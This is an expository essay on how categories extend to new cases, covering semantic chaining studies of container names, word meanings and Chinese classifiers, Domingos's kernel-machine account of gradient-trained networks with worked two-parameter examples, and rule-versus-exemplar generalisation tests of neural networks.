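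The philosopher Mark Wilson described a case in which the order of encounters affects how a whole community extends its words. Some islanders who have never seen an aeroplane have a word for birds and a word for houses. If they first see an aeroplane flying overhead, they call it a bird, and they go on calling aeroplanes birds when they find one on the ground. If they first find one on the ground with people living in it, they call it a house, and when they later see one in the air, they say that some houses fly. In both cases, they think they are applying the word to a new case in the obvious way, not changing its meaning.

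The islanders who call an aeroplane a "bird" would be wrong if their word already picked out a biological kind, in the way that "water" may pick out H₂O whatever people think about it. But perhaps every bird they had seen was both an animal and a large thing that flew, and they had never needed to choose between the two. In that case, their earlier use of the word neither required nor ruled out applying it to aeroplanes.

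Calling the aeroplane a fish would have been strange in either history, so the example doesn't show that any verdict would have been acceptable. The question can also be settled over time. After a generation of calling aeroplanes birds, a child who refuses to do so has misunderstood the island's word. By then the islanders' language may well have a correct answer, though that answer depends on what they happened to see first.

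### Pencils, swords and injections

The islanders are imaginary, but linguists have found similar patterns in real languages. George Lakoff made chaining well known in *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987). *Chaining and the growth of linguistic categories* (Habibi, Kemp and Xu, 2020) describes one of his main examples, the Japanese classifier *hon*. A classifier is a word that speakers put between a number and a noun, rather like "sheets" in "two sheets of paper". Speakers mostly use *hon* for long thin things such as pencils and sticks. They also use it for martial arts contests with long thin swords and for injections with long thin needles.

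A sword contest has little in common with an injection, but each is linked to the central cases. Lakoff called a category like this radial, because its chains spread out from a centre. The explanation is appealing, but it is easy to find a link between two things after learning that they share a name, since, as Goodman would point out, any two things are alike in some way. A harder test is to predict the name of a new thing from the names of earlier ones.

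### Bottles and jars in historical order

Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999) asked Chinese, English and Spanish speakers to name sixty containers. Some containers were quite unlike the average member of their category but very similar to one particular member, which is the pattern chaining would produce. But the data had no dates, so they couldn't show whether the names had spread from one object to the next.

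In *Semantic chaining and efficient communication*, Xu, Regier and Malt (2015) dated each container by finding the year when the usual English phrase for it, such as "baby bottle", began to become more common in American books from 1800 to 2000. "Glass bottle" dates from 1801 by this method, "iodine bottle" from 1857, "baby bottle" from 1928 and "plastic bottle" from 1952. They then went through the containers in historical order and predicted the name of each from the names of earlier ones, measuring the similarity of two containers by how often people had sorted them into the same pile.

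In all three languages, the nearest-neighbour rule predicted the names better than a rule that summed similarity over each whole category, and better than always choosing the largest category. It also did better with the containers in their real order than it did on average when the researchers shuffled them into 100,000 random orders.

The shuffling is the most interesting part, because it suggests that the order in which the containers appeared affected the names people use now. However, the dates are rough, and the researchers used the English dates for Spanish and Chinese too because there were too few old books to search in those languages. *Supplementary material for Historical semantic chaining and efficient communication* (2016), which accompanies the fuller version of the study, lists the phrases. Nine of the sixty containers are described only as "glass jar" and another nine only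 as "plastic container", so the method can't be used to work out which glass jar came first. The advantage of chaining over summed similarity was also less certain in Spanish, which has many small categories and so less room for chains.

### The order in which words gained their meanings

Old words also gain new meanings, as "face" did when people began to use it for the front of a building or a clock. Ramiro, Malt and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Mental Algorithms in the Historical Emergence of Word Meanings*, using 6,318 common English words and dates from a historical thesaurus that covers more than a thousand years. Each method they tested started with a word's oldest meaning and predicted which of its other recorded meanings came next.

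They measured similarity using the thesaurus's hierarchy of topics. One meaning of "game", a celebration, is five levels down, and another, an ancient sporting contest, is six levels down. The two meanings share the top two levels, so their similarity is 2 × 2 ÷ (5 + 6), or 4/11.

The study compared five methods of predicting a word's next meaning from its existing ones. The methods choose the candidate most similar to the existing meanings on average, to the most central one, to the oldest, to the most recent, or to any single one, which is called nearest-neighbour chaining. All five did better than chance, and chaining did best.

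Ramiro and colleagues think this is because chaining takes little effort. In a simulation with 15 random points, they added up the lengths of the links each method made between old and new meanings. The total was 2.9 for chaining, 5.7 for links to the most central meaning and 9.9 for links to the oldest one. Short links are presumably easier for people to make and understand. But the methods only ordered a known set of meanings. Predicting that "mouse" would come to mean a computer device, rather than something else small and grey, would be much harder.

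### How Chinese classifiers grew

Habibi and colleagues gave their models a task closer to the learner's. Chinese also has classifiers, and when a new noun enters the language, speakers must choose a classifier for it. They collected 8,371 noun-classifier pairs and predicted, year by year from 1951 to 2003, which of 127 classifiers people would use with each new noun. They measured the similarity of nouns by how their English translations are used in text, because Chinese text would have revealed the classifiers.

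"Referendum", for example, appeared around 2000 with the classifier *cì*, which speakers already used with similar nouns such as "speech" and "funding". Once "referendum" had that classifier, the model was more likely to predict *cì* for the next noun that resembled it.

Choosing at random was right 1.6% of the time, and always choosing the classifier with the most nouns so far was right 29.6% of the time. The best results came from an exemplar model that compared a new noun with all earlier ones and favoured classifiers that already had many nouns. It did better than a prototype model with a moving average, and both did better than the nearest-neighbour rule. So a classifier gains new nouns partly because they are similar to the nouns it already has and partly because it already has many.

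This seems to conflict with the results for containers and word meanings, where the nearest neighbour did best. An exemplar model turns into the nearest-neighbour rule when its sensitivity is high enough, so it should be able to do at least as well everywhere. Habibi and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ, but they suspect that the different measures of similarity are partly responsible. They also admit that their prototype model was very simple, and that a single position for each noun can't represent the way an injection involves a needle. Their study therefore can't test Lakoff's explanation of *hon* directly.

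In a simulation, the same researchers used each kind of model to grow categories from three random starting points. The exemplar model's categories covered a larger area than the prototype model's but were no harder to tell apart. A category can apparently become less compact without being confused with its neighbours.

### Clusters within a word

More recent work suggests that neither extreme is necessary. Yu and Xu (2025), in *Infinite Mixture Chaining*, describe a model that groups the earlier uses of a word into clusters and compares a new use with the centre of each. To decide how many clusters to store, it minimises

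(sum of squared distances from each use to the centre of its cluster) + λ × (number of clusters)

where λ is the price of remembering one more cluster. For two uses at 0 and 4, storing them separately costs 2λ. Storing only their average, 2, costs 2² + 2² + λ = 8 + λ, so the model merges them if λ is above 8. With λ at zero this becomes an exemplar model, and with a very large λ it becomes a prototype model.

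Yu and Xu tested the cluster model on Chinese classifiers and on 150 years of English verbs and adjectives. Exemplar models had done best in an earlier study of adjectives by Grewal and Xu (2020). The cluster model predicted new uses about as well as the exemplar model. For verbs, the exemplar model stored more than 32 times as many points and was less than one percentage point more accurate. The clusters also show how a verb's uses spread. In the 1900s, the things people wrote about storing formed four clusters, one of them for foods such as corn and flour. By the 1980s there were seven, including a new one for information technology.

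The researchers also compared the models with people's judgments of how much 37 English words had changed in meaning since the nineteenth century. The correlation was 0.27 for the cluster model, 0.25 for the prototype model and about zero for the exemplar model. With so few words, the first two figures are weak evidence and the difference between them means very little. Still, a model that predicts a word's next use well can give poor estimates of how much its meaning has changed.

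### What keeps a category from spreading

Even if every verdict can lead to another, "bottle" doesn't cover nearly everything in the kitchen, partly because other words compete for the same cases. In the example with A and B, the case at 7.5 can go to A only because B has nothing closer than 10.

Listeners also need to know what speakers mean. Xu and colleagues imagine a speaker who names a particular container and a listener who assigns a probability to each container the speaker could mean. If the intended container gets a probability of ¼, the information lost is log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits, and the loss grows as that probability falls. A word for a compact group of similar things generally loses less information than a word for a long chain.

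For each language, the researchers generated 100,000 imaginary naming systems by chaining, with the same number and sizes of categories as the real one. The real systems allowed more efficient communication than nearly all of the imaginary ones. In English, the containers called "bottle" form several short chains around a few central examples, such as the iodine bottle and the baby bottle, rather than one long chain. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends a related account of efficient communication to names for containers and animals, using Dutch and French data for the containers.

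This supports the idea that the need to be understood limits drift, though the comparison may exaggerate the effect. The imaginary systems added each new member at random, with similar things more likely to be added, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule always follows the closest link. Real categories might be more compact than the imaginary ones for that reason alone.

Speakers can also combine words into a new one instead of stretching an old one. *Word reuse and combination support efficient communication of emerging concepts* (2024) compares the two strategies: reuse, as in "mouse" for the computer device, and combination, as in "armchair". A speaker who calls the learner's vessel a "coffee bowl" tells the listener much more than one who calls it a "bowl". But a coffee bowl is presumably still a bowl, so the longer name makes the category of bowls easier to use without making it smaller.

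A word's meaning can still drift if people drop its old uses as they add new ones. *Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon* tracked the meanings of roughly 100 words over time and found that most had changed significantly. "Monitor" at first referred mostly to a type of ship, then appeared mostly in newspaper names, and later was used mostly as a verb meaning "observe".

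### When drift is a fault

The learner who ended up calling an average cup a bowl fairly clearly went wrong by treating her own guesses as lessons. Somebody told her that the coffee vessel was a bowl, but she guessed the rest. If she had stored only the judgments that other speakers confirmed, somebody would have corrected her long before she reached the teacup. She could also have stored her guesses but given them less weight than her original examples.

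A whole community can't check its guesses in the same way. If all English speakers had gradually come to call narrow coffee vessels "bowls", there would be no better-informed speakers to correct them. It would be odd to say that people have been misusing "bottle" since 1952 just because the earlier bottles were glass.

Sometimes, though, something other than past verdicts decides what belongs. Suppose a mint made each quarter by copying the previous one, and every copy came out 0.01 inches wider. No one could see the difference between one coin and the next, but the hundredth copy would be two inches across, about twice the legal diameter. The mint should compare every coin with the original standard, however similar it is to the one before it.

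Many cases are less clear. Suppose a town passed a rule in 1900 that shops must take back empty bottles, and somebody brings in a plastic one in 1960. By then everyone calls it a bottle. If the town wanted to reuse the glass, it would be a mistake to apply the rule to plastic because the word has spread. If it wanted to keep rubbish off the streets, the rule should cover the plastic bottle too. If nobody in 1900 had thought about which of these they wanted, the people of 1960 will have to decide.

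## Writing a trained network as a comparison with its training cases

People who extend a word usually remember some of the things it already applies to, but a trained neural network doesn't keep its training cases. It calculates an answer from only the new input and its adjustable numbers, called parameters. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that a network still extends a concept by comparing new cases with learned ones. He derived a formula that writes the network's output as a sum over its training cases, each weighted by its similarity to the new one.

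### Kernel machines and exemplar models

A kernel machine is a predictor of the form

f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ × K(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the new case, the xᵢ are the training cases, K is a kernel, and b and the coefficients aᵢ are numbers that the machine learns. If cups have the label +1 and bowls −1, a positive f(x) means "cup".

A kernel K is a similarity function that is symmetric and positive semi-definite. Symmetry means that the coffee vessel is exactly as similar to the teacup as the teacup is to the coffee vessel. (Tversky's contrast model is not symmetric when its weights for the two sets of unshared features differ.) Positive semi-definiteness means that the following total is never negative. If we give each case in a set any number, we get the total by multiplying K for every ordered pair of cases, including each case paired with itself, by the pair's two numbers and adding up the results.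 In effect, a kernel describes each case by a list of numbers, possibly an infinitely long one, and takes the dot product of two lists by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products.

The exemplar model is nearly a kernel machine. Its exponential similarity function is a kernel, so we can give every stored cup a coefficient of +1 and every stored bowl −1, and set b to 0. With c = 1 and equal weights on width and use, the coffee vessel scores 0.2995 − 0.4045 = −0.105, so the model classifies it as a bowl, as before.

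The exemplar model turns those sums into probabilities by dividing each by their total, whereas ALCOVE, which learns its coefficients, uses the difference between the sums. The two methods can give very different results for very unusual vessels, whose sums are both small. If the sums are 0.001 for the cups and 0.0001 for the bowls, dividing gives "cup" a probability of 0.91. The difference is only 0.0009, so a model that uses it will give "cup" and "bowl" almost equal probabilities.

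Learned coefficients can also override similarity. Suppose two stored vessels have a similarity of 0.99 to each other and 1 to themselves, but one is a cup and the other a bowl. To give them outputs of +1 and −1, a kernel machine with b = 0 needs coefficients of 100 and −100. A tiny difference between a new vessel's similarities to the two could then determine whether the machine classifies it as a cup or a bowl. People who train kernel machines therefore usually penalise large coefficients, accepting some errors on the learned cases to do better on new ones.

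### How gradient descent produces a kernel

Gradient descent, which ALCOVE uses to adjust its attention, is also the usual way of training a network. Each step changes every parameter by a small amount, proportional to the slope of the total error on the training cases, in the direction that reduces that error.

Domingos makes the steps infinitely small, so that training becomes a smooth movement through time, t. Call the parameters wⱼ and the total error L. The derivation then goes like this:

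1. Each parameter moves against its own slope: dwⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂wⱼ.

2. Take any case x, whether or not the network trained on it. Its output changes only because the parameters change, so by the chain rule df(x)/dt = Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂wⱼ × dwⱼ/dt.

3. Substituting the first line into the second gives df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂wⱼ × ∂L/∂wⱼ.

4. The error depends on the parameters only through the outputs for the training cases. Let eᵢ be the slope of the error as the output for xᵢ rises. Then ∂L/∂wⱼ = Σᵢ eᵢ × ∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ. If the error for each case is ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is the label, then eᵢ is just f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, the amount by which the output is too high.

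5. Putting this into the third line and grouping the terms by training case gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ eᵢ × Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂wⱼ × ∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ

6. Adding up these changes from the start of training to its end, at time T, gives

f(x) at the end = f(x) at the start − Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ × Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

The tangent kernel Kₜ is the dot product of two lists, one for each case. Each list records how strongly the network's output for that case responds to each parameter. Two cases are similar in this sense if changing the same parameters moves both outputs in the same direction, so correcting the network on one also changes its output for the other.

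Domingos then puts this in the standard form using the path kernel, K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, which is the tangent kernel added up over training. Dividing each training case's term by its path kernel leaves a coefficient aᵢ, the average of −eᵢ over training, weighted toward the moments when x and xᵢ were more similar. The result is f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ × K(x, xᵢ), where b is the output before training.

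Domingos argues from this that gradient descent only selects from features the network's design already supplies, and that the finished parameters are a "superposition of the training examples". This would also help explain why networks can fail badly on inputs unlike any they trained on. Many researchers think instead that deep networks succeed because they discover new ways of representing their data.

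### A coffee vessel in inches and in hands

A network with two parameters is small enough to train by hand. Its input is two numbers that describe a vessel. The first is 1 if people drink from the vessel and −1 if they eat from it. The second is 4½ minus its width in inches. A cup 2½ inches wide is at (1, 2) and is labeled +1, and a bowl 6½ inches wide is at (−1, −2) and is labeled −1. The coffee vessel is as wide as the bowl but is for drinking, so it is at (1, −2).

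The network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both parameters start at zero. The output responds to w₁ by x₁ and to w₂ by x₂, so the tangent kernel is simply the dot product of the two vessels' descriptions, and it stays the same throughout training. For linear models like this one, as Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, point out, the formula is exact even with steps of ordinary size. Here is the training with a step size of 0.05:

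| Steps taken | w₁ | w₂ | Output for the cup | Output for the bowl | Output for the coffee vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.875 | −0.875 | −0.525 |
| Very many | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | −1 | −0.6 |

The coffee vessel ends up as a bowl. To write this as a kernel sum, note that each step adds 0.05 times the remaining error to the cup's coefficient, which comes to 0.05 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.1. The bowl's coefficient is −0.1 for the same reason. The coffee vessel's kernel value is 1 × 1 + (−2) × 2 = −3 with the cup and 3 with the bowl, so

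f(coffee vessel) = 0.1 × (−3) + (−0.1) × 3 = −0.6

Now measure the widths in hands instead, the four-inch unit people use for the height of horses. The cup is at (1, 0.5), the bowl at (−1, −0.5) and the coffee vessel at (1, −0.5). Training ends with w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.4. The coefficients are 0.4 and −0.4, and the coffee vessel's kernel values are 0.75 with the cup and −0.75 with the bowl:

f(coffee vessel) = 0.4 × 0.75 + (−0.4) × (−0.75) = +0.6

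The coffee vessel is now classified as a cup, although the vessels are the same size as before and both networks classify the known cup and bowl perfectly. If the cup's narrowness is s in some unit, the coffee vessel's score is (1 − s²) ÷ (1 + s²), which is positive when s is below 1 and negative when it is above 1. Switching from inches to hands divides narrowness's contribution to every kernel value by 16, so the unit acts as a weight. Engineers often rescale all features to have the same spread. In this example, that makes s equal to 1 and the score zero, the same tie the learner got when she gave shape and use equal weights.

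The starting parameters also affect the final score. Suppose the network that uses inches starts with w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = −0.2. It initially scores both known vessels 0, as before, but scores the coffee vessel 0.8. Training only adds multiples of the known vessels' descriptions to the parameters, which can't remove that 0.8, so the final score is −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 and the network classifies the vessel as a cup. The 0.8 is b in the formula, and it doesn't depend on resemblance to learned cases.

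*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) describes a similar problem in a network that learned the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. One of its six units switched on only for inputs above 2, so training never adjusted that unit. The network did worse on new inputs than one whose units all switched on somewhere in the training range.

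The kernel in these sums also differs somewhat from what people ordinarily mean by similarity. The cup's kernel value is 5 with itself but 50 with an imaginary case at (10, 20), which makes the cup ten times as "similar" to a distant case as to itself. Dividing each kernel value by the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors, would fix this, but the sum would then no longer give the network's output.

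### Whether the result is really a kernel machine

Domingos acknowledges in a remark after the proof that the coefficients and b depend on the new case. In an ordinary kernel machine, a rice bowl from training has the same coefficient whatever the new vessel is, but in Domingos's formula it can have a different one for every new vessel. If the coefficients can vary with x in any way, almost any output fits the formula, whatever the kernel. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) remark in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* that the result can be "much more complex than a typical kernel machine".

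Courtois and colleagues find this dependence hard to interpret, and suggest stopping at step 6, before the division. They say the proof establishes that the *rate of change* of the output is a kernel machine at every moment. This seems the better way to put it, because the division can fail. Suppose a training case's tangent kernel with the new case is 1 during the first half of training and −1 during the second, and its eᵢ is −1 in the first half and −0.5 in the second. If each half lasts one unit of time, the case adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the output. But its path kernel is 1 − 1 = 0, so no coefficient can be multiplied by it to give 0.5.

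The proof also assumes infinitely small steps. Courtois and colleagues give a version for ordinary steps, but it has an error that grows with the squares of the step sizes. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes the error. Each training step moves the parameters along a straight line whose direction depends on the training cases' gradients (their lists of responses to the parameters) at the start of the step. So Bell and colleagues hold those gradients fixed and average the new case's gradient along the line. They also make the untrained network give the same output for every input, so that b is a constant. They used 200 points along each step to get a close match for a network that reads handwritten digits.

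In general, their method gives one kernel machine per training step, and the network's output is the sum of these machines. They combine into a single machine if every eᵢ stays constant during training. Bell and colleagues show that this happens in classifiers with the standard error measure when the output is taken to be the logarithm of each class's probability, because eᵢ is then always −1 for the right class. A training case that the network has already learned then loses its influence through the kernel, since the logarithm of a probability close to 1 hardly responds to the parameters. Bell and colleagues observe that late in training, only the few cases the network still gets wrong keep adding to the kernel values. Their kernel therefore reflects both how alike two cases are and how well the network has learned them.

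In practice, most training uses small random batches of cases, and often an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Guo and colleagues proved versions of the formula for Adam and three other methods. These versions give the average output over the random choice of batches, with an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. They assume smoother networks than many in use. With an adaptive optimiser, a parameter whose recent slopes were large counts for less in the kernel. Training the same network on the same vessels with different optimisers may therefore lead to different comparisons between vessels.

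*Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026), by the same three researchers, adds more precise corrections. One correction compares cases through the curvature of the error, which can be negative, so this comparison need not be a kernel in the strict sense. Random batches add another term, which depends on how much the batches vary. In the talk *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, Morel (2026) describes the corrected formula as still interpolating between the training cases. That description fits most of the formula, but the batch term isn't a sum of similarities to particular cases.

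### Kernels that stay fixed and kernels that learn

A trained network is an ordinary kernel machine when it is infinitely wide, meaning that its layers have infinitely many units, and its starting parameters have a suitable scale. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that the tangent kernel of such a network stays constant throughout training. Roughly, the network has so many parameters that each has to change only a tiny amount, so the outputs keep responding to them in the same way. Chen and colleagues proved that, with the right error measure and penalty, an infinitely wide network matches a support vector machine, a standard type of kernel machine. For networks of finite width, the difference between the network and the support vector machine shrinks as the width grows.

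In an infinitely wide network, the training examples determine the coefficients but not the kernel. The network's design determines which similarities count, and how much, before training begins.

Networks of ordinary width are different, because their kernels change as they learn. A small change to the two-parameter network shows how. Let its output be w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂, with both parameters starting at 0.1. The tangent kernel is now 4w₁² × x₁x₁′ + 4w₂² × x₂x₂′, where x′ is the other vessel, so the weight on each feature depends on that feature's parameter. With very small steps, training ends like this:

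| | Widths in inches | Widths in hands |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel weight on use, before and after training | 0.04, 0.27 | 0.04, 3.80 |
| Kernel weight on narrowness, before and after training | 0.04, 1.86 | 0.04, 0.39 |
| Final score of the coffee vessel | −0.86 | +0.90 |

With measurements in inches, narrowness ends up with almost seven times the weight of use, while in hands, use ends up with almost ten times the weight of narrowness. The two features predicted the names equally well, so the labels gave no reason for either preference. The feature with the larger numbers got larger corrections at first, which raised its weight and made its later corrections larger still. In such cases ALCOVE only preserved its initial preference, but this network amplifies a small initial preference into a large one.

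When the labels favour some respects, the same flexibility can help. Guo and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a circle from points inside a slightly smaller disc. A point's 100 nearest training points by ordinary distance included both groups. By the end of training, most of the 100 nearest by the tangent kernel had the same label as the point itself. Courtois and colleagues had earlier tried a version with a wider gap between the circle and the disc, and the neighbours by the two measures were much alike. The distance between categories also mattered in Pothos and Reppa's study of people's similarity ratings.

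A kernel that works well for the training cases may not work well for other cases. After Guo and colleagues trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, those digits formed clear clusters in a map based on the tangent kernel, but the digits 5 to 9 did not. Morel's talk reported that another network, trained on all ten handwritten digits, classified 77 of 100 printed digits correctly and mistook four of the ten printed 6s for 5s. Handwritten letters such as M and U had a low similarity to every digit.

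Courtois and colleagues take failures of this kind as support for Domingos. They trained a network on 10,000 outlines to fill in the shape inside each one. Its answers overlapped the correct ones by 99.8% on new outlines like those, but by only 51% on a much more complicated shape. The simple method of going along each row and switching between "outside" and "inside" at every crossing of the outline would have worked on both. They conclude that the network had learned only to compare new outlines with familiar ones.

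Yet they also describe a network that did learn the general method, for single rows of pixels. Its design suited the task unusually well, and after training on rows with ten crossings, it made almost no errors on rows with twenty. A formula of Domingos's kind should apply to both this network and the one that failed, so the formula alone can't explain the failure. The difference in results must come from the networks' kernels, and so from the designs that produced them.

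### Reading the weights from a trained network

Because a network's kernel can change during training, it would be useful to know which respects it ends up comparing. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose a way to find out. For each training case, they calculate how much the output would change if each *input* changed slightly. (The tangent kernel asks the same question about each parameter.) They arrange the products of every pair of these numbers in a square table, and then average the tables over all n training cases:

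M = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) lists the output's response to each input, and M is called the average gradient outer product. The diagonal entries of M show how sensitive the output is to each input, and the other entries show which inputs the output responds to together. In the first two-parameter network, with widths in inches, the responses are 0.2 and 0.4 for every vessel, so the diagonal entries are their squares, 0.04 for use and 0.16 for narrowness.

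Radhakrishnan and colleagues hypothesize that each layer of a trained network stretches its inputs in proportion to this table, calculated for that layer. They proved this only for some special cases. In experiments on 121 data sets, the median correlation between the table and the layer's actual stretching was above 0.85.

The table can show that a network compares cases in surprising respects. One network judged with 90.79% accuracy whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick, but the table suggested that it relied on their eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced accuracy by only 3.66%, while doing the same with the eyes reduced it by 27.22%. When the researchers trained a network to tell trucks from planes in pictures with a small star in the corner, gold for trucks and black for planes, it came to rely on the star alone.

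The same idea can give an ordinary kernel machine the ability to learn its weights. Radhakrishnan and colleagues start with a kernel that treats all inputs equally, fit the machine, calculate M from it, put M into the kernel and repeat. The kernel is

K_M(x, z) = exp(−γ × √((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)))

which has the same form as similarity in the exemplar model, with γ as the sensitivity and the diagonal of M supplying the attention weights. The other entries let the machine stretch the space diagonally, which ALCOVE can't do. On the 121 data sets, this "recursive feature machine" averaged 85.37% accuracy, compared with 83.76% for the same kind of kernel without learned weights and 79.37% for neural networks in an earlier comparison. Learning the weights helped, then, but the fixed kernel was already good.

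*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) writes the recursive feature machine as the familiar sum over training cases, with the learnable table inside the kernel. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses these machines to find "concept vectors", the main directions in the table. A concept can depend on a combination of several directions, so one isn't always enough.

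In the two-parameter network, with widths in inches, the coffee vessel is 4 from the cup and 2 from the bowl by ordinary distance. By the learned distance, which uses M, it is 1.6 from the cup and 0.4 from the bowl. These equal the differences between the network's scores, which are 1 for the cup, −0.6 for the coffee vessel and −1 for the bowl. So the coffee vessel is close to the bowl by this measure because the network scores them alike. The match won't be exact in larger networks, because they respond to their inputs differently from case to case. But using a distance learned from a network's scores to explain those scores still risks circularity.

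### Whether the formula answers Goodman

Under the tangent kernel, two cases are similar to the extent that the same changes to the parameters move both outputs. This meets Goodman's demand to specify the respect in which things are similar. The measure is precise, and it can be calculated without anyone listing properties. But it captures only one respect, and it depends on a design, units and an optimiser that people chose.

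The fact that one can write a rule as a kernel machine also says very little about the rule. Take "cup only if it is narrow and for drinking", one of the four rules that fitted the learner's six vessels. Let g(x) be 1 if the rule makes x a cup and −1 if it makes x a bowl, and define K(x, z) = g(x) × g(z). This is a perfectly good kernel. It makes two vessels similar if the rule gives them the same name. With a coefficient of ½ for one known cup and −½ for one known bowl, the kernel machine gives

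f(x) = ½ × g(x) × 1 − ½ × g(x) × (−1) = g(x)

which is the rule itself. The same trick works for the other three rules, two of which make the coffee vessel a cup. Someone who applied a strict definition and never compared anything would be a kernel machine too.

As with the exemplar model's settings, the claim has content only if one can calculate the kernel without first knowing the verdicts. For an infinitely wide network, one can calculate it from the network's design, then use it with the labels to predict the verdict on the coffee vessel. If very wide networks kept giving a different verdict, the theory would be wrong.

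With an ordinary network, one needs to know how the output for the coffee vessel responded to every parameter at every stage of training. Anyone who knows all that already has the trained network and could get its verdict much more easily by running it. Bell and colleagues add that the kernel may not be unique. Their method follows a straight line between successive parameter settings, but they say that changing the parameters one at a time would be equally valid and would give a kernel machine with the same outputs. So knowing all of a network's verdicts may not be enough to determine which similarity function it uses.

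For ordinary networks, the theorem mostly restates what the network does in terms of similarity, but the restatement is useful as a record of where a verdict came from. The cup and the bowl each contributed −0.3 to the coffee vessel's score in the network that used inches, and +0.3 in the one that used hands. An engineer could quickly trace the disagreement to the weight on narrowness, but would need information from outside both sums to decide what that weight should be.

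## Testing which respects a vision model uses

To learn which respects a network uses to compare images, an engineer can look inside it, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did when they read weights from a network's gradients. Researchers more often test a network as psychologists test people, by showing it cases that resemble one learned category in one respect and a different category in another, and recording its answers. Several tests of this kind have given conflicting results, even for the same network design.

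### Holding back one combination

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) borrowed the test in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* from experiments on people. Every case has two features. The researchers choose one, the discriminant, to determine the correct label, and the other is a distractor. They then train a learner on cases that leave out one combination of feature values and test it on that combination.

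Their illustration uses coloured shapes with invented names, but vessels work equally well. Suppose use is the discriminant and shape the distractor, so that "cup" is the correct answer for the coffee vessel. There are three ways to train the learner, each with as many cups as bowls:

- Cue conflict: the cups are narrow and for drinking, and the bowls are wide and for eating. This is the lesson she actually had.
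- Zero shot: every vessel is narrow, the cups are for drinking and the bowls are for eating. She has never seen a wide vessel.
- Partial exposure: this is the same as zero shot, except that some of the bowls are wide.

After partial exposure, two of the four rules that fitted her original lesson still fit: "go by use" and "cup only if it is narrow and for drinking". A learner who prefers the rule with fewer features goes by use and calls the coffee vessel a cup. A learner who compares the vessel with stored examples has a reason to hesitate, because it now has the same shape as some of the bowls and none of the cups.

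Here is what an exemplar model does with four training vessels if each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.1:

| Training | Summed similarity to cups | Summed similarity to bowls | Probability of "cup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Zero shot | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Partial exposure | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

Dasgupta and colleagues calculate two scores from a learner's accuracy on the missing combination:

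feature-level bias = accuracy after cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule bias = accuracy after zero shot − accuracy after partial exposure

The first score runs from −0.5, for a learner who always follows the distractor, to 0.5, for one who always follows the discriminant. The second is zero if the wide bowls make no difference to the learner, as when the learner goes by use alone. If we treat the probabilities above as accuracies, the exemplar model scores 0 on the first and 0.91 − 0.65 = 0.26 on the second.

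A learner can get a high second score by following an explicit rule instead of comparing cases. For example, someone who noticed that every wide vessel so far was a bowl might adopt the rule "cups are the narrow ones for drinking". Her rule would fit the training cases, and her answer counts as wrong only because the researchers chose use as the discriminant.

### What the scores were

The researchers first tried the measures on points in a plane, with neither feature easier to learn than the other. A linear model, which can only add up the two features, had an exemplar-versus-rule bias of zero. Adding the product of the features as an input made the bias positive, and a penalty that encourages a model to use few features brought it back to zero. Gaussian processes, which predict from kernel similarity to the training cases, had a high bias, and it rose when similarity fell more steeply with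 distance, as in the exemplar model with high sensitivity. Neural networks had a bias between those of the linear model and the Gaussian processes, and widening a small network raised its bias.

The scores for linear models and Gaussian processes are reassuring, because these are cases where we already know roughly how the learner works. For text and photographs, the results were:

| Task | Accuracy after zero shot | Accuracy after partial exposure | Exemplar-versus-rule bias |
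|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (distractor: the word "film") | 84% | 30.1% | 0.54 |
| Is a blond man a man? (distractor: hair colour) | 75.1% | 60.2% | 0.15 |
| Is a blond man blond? (distractor: sex) | 68.2% | 49.8% | 0.18 |

The largest number comes from the film reviews, but it isn't the clearest evidence. After cue conflict, that network was right only 19.7% of the time, so it followed the word "film" about four times in five. The word was evidently much easier to learn than the sentiment, which could explain much of the drop after partial exposure. Dasgupta and colleagues also compared six pairs of features in photographs of faces, and found that the exemplar-versus-rule bias depended on which feature was easier. But their fitted line still gave a positive bias when the two features were equally easy.

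A practical consequence of the second row of the table is that the network recognised blond men as men more often when the researchers removed every photograph of a blond woman from the training data. Those photographs had made blond hair look like a sign of being a woman, even though more varied examples usually help a learner.

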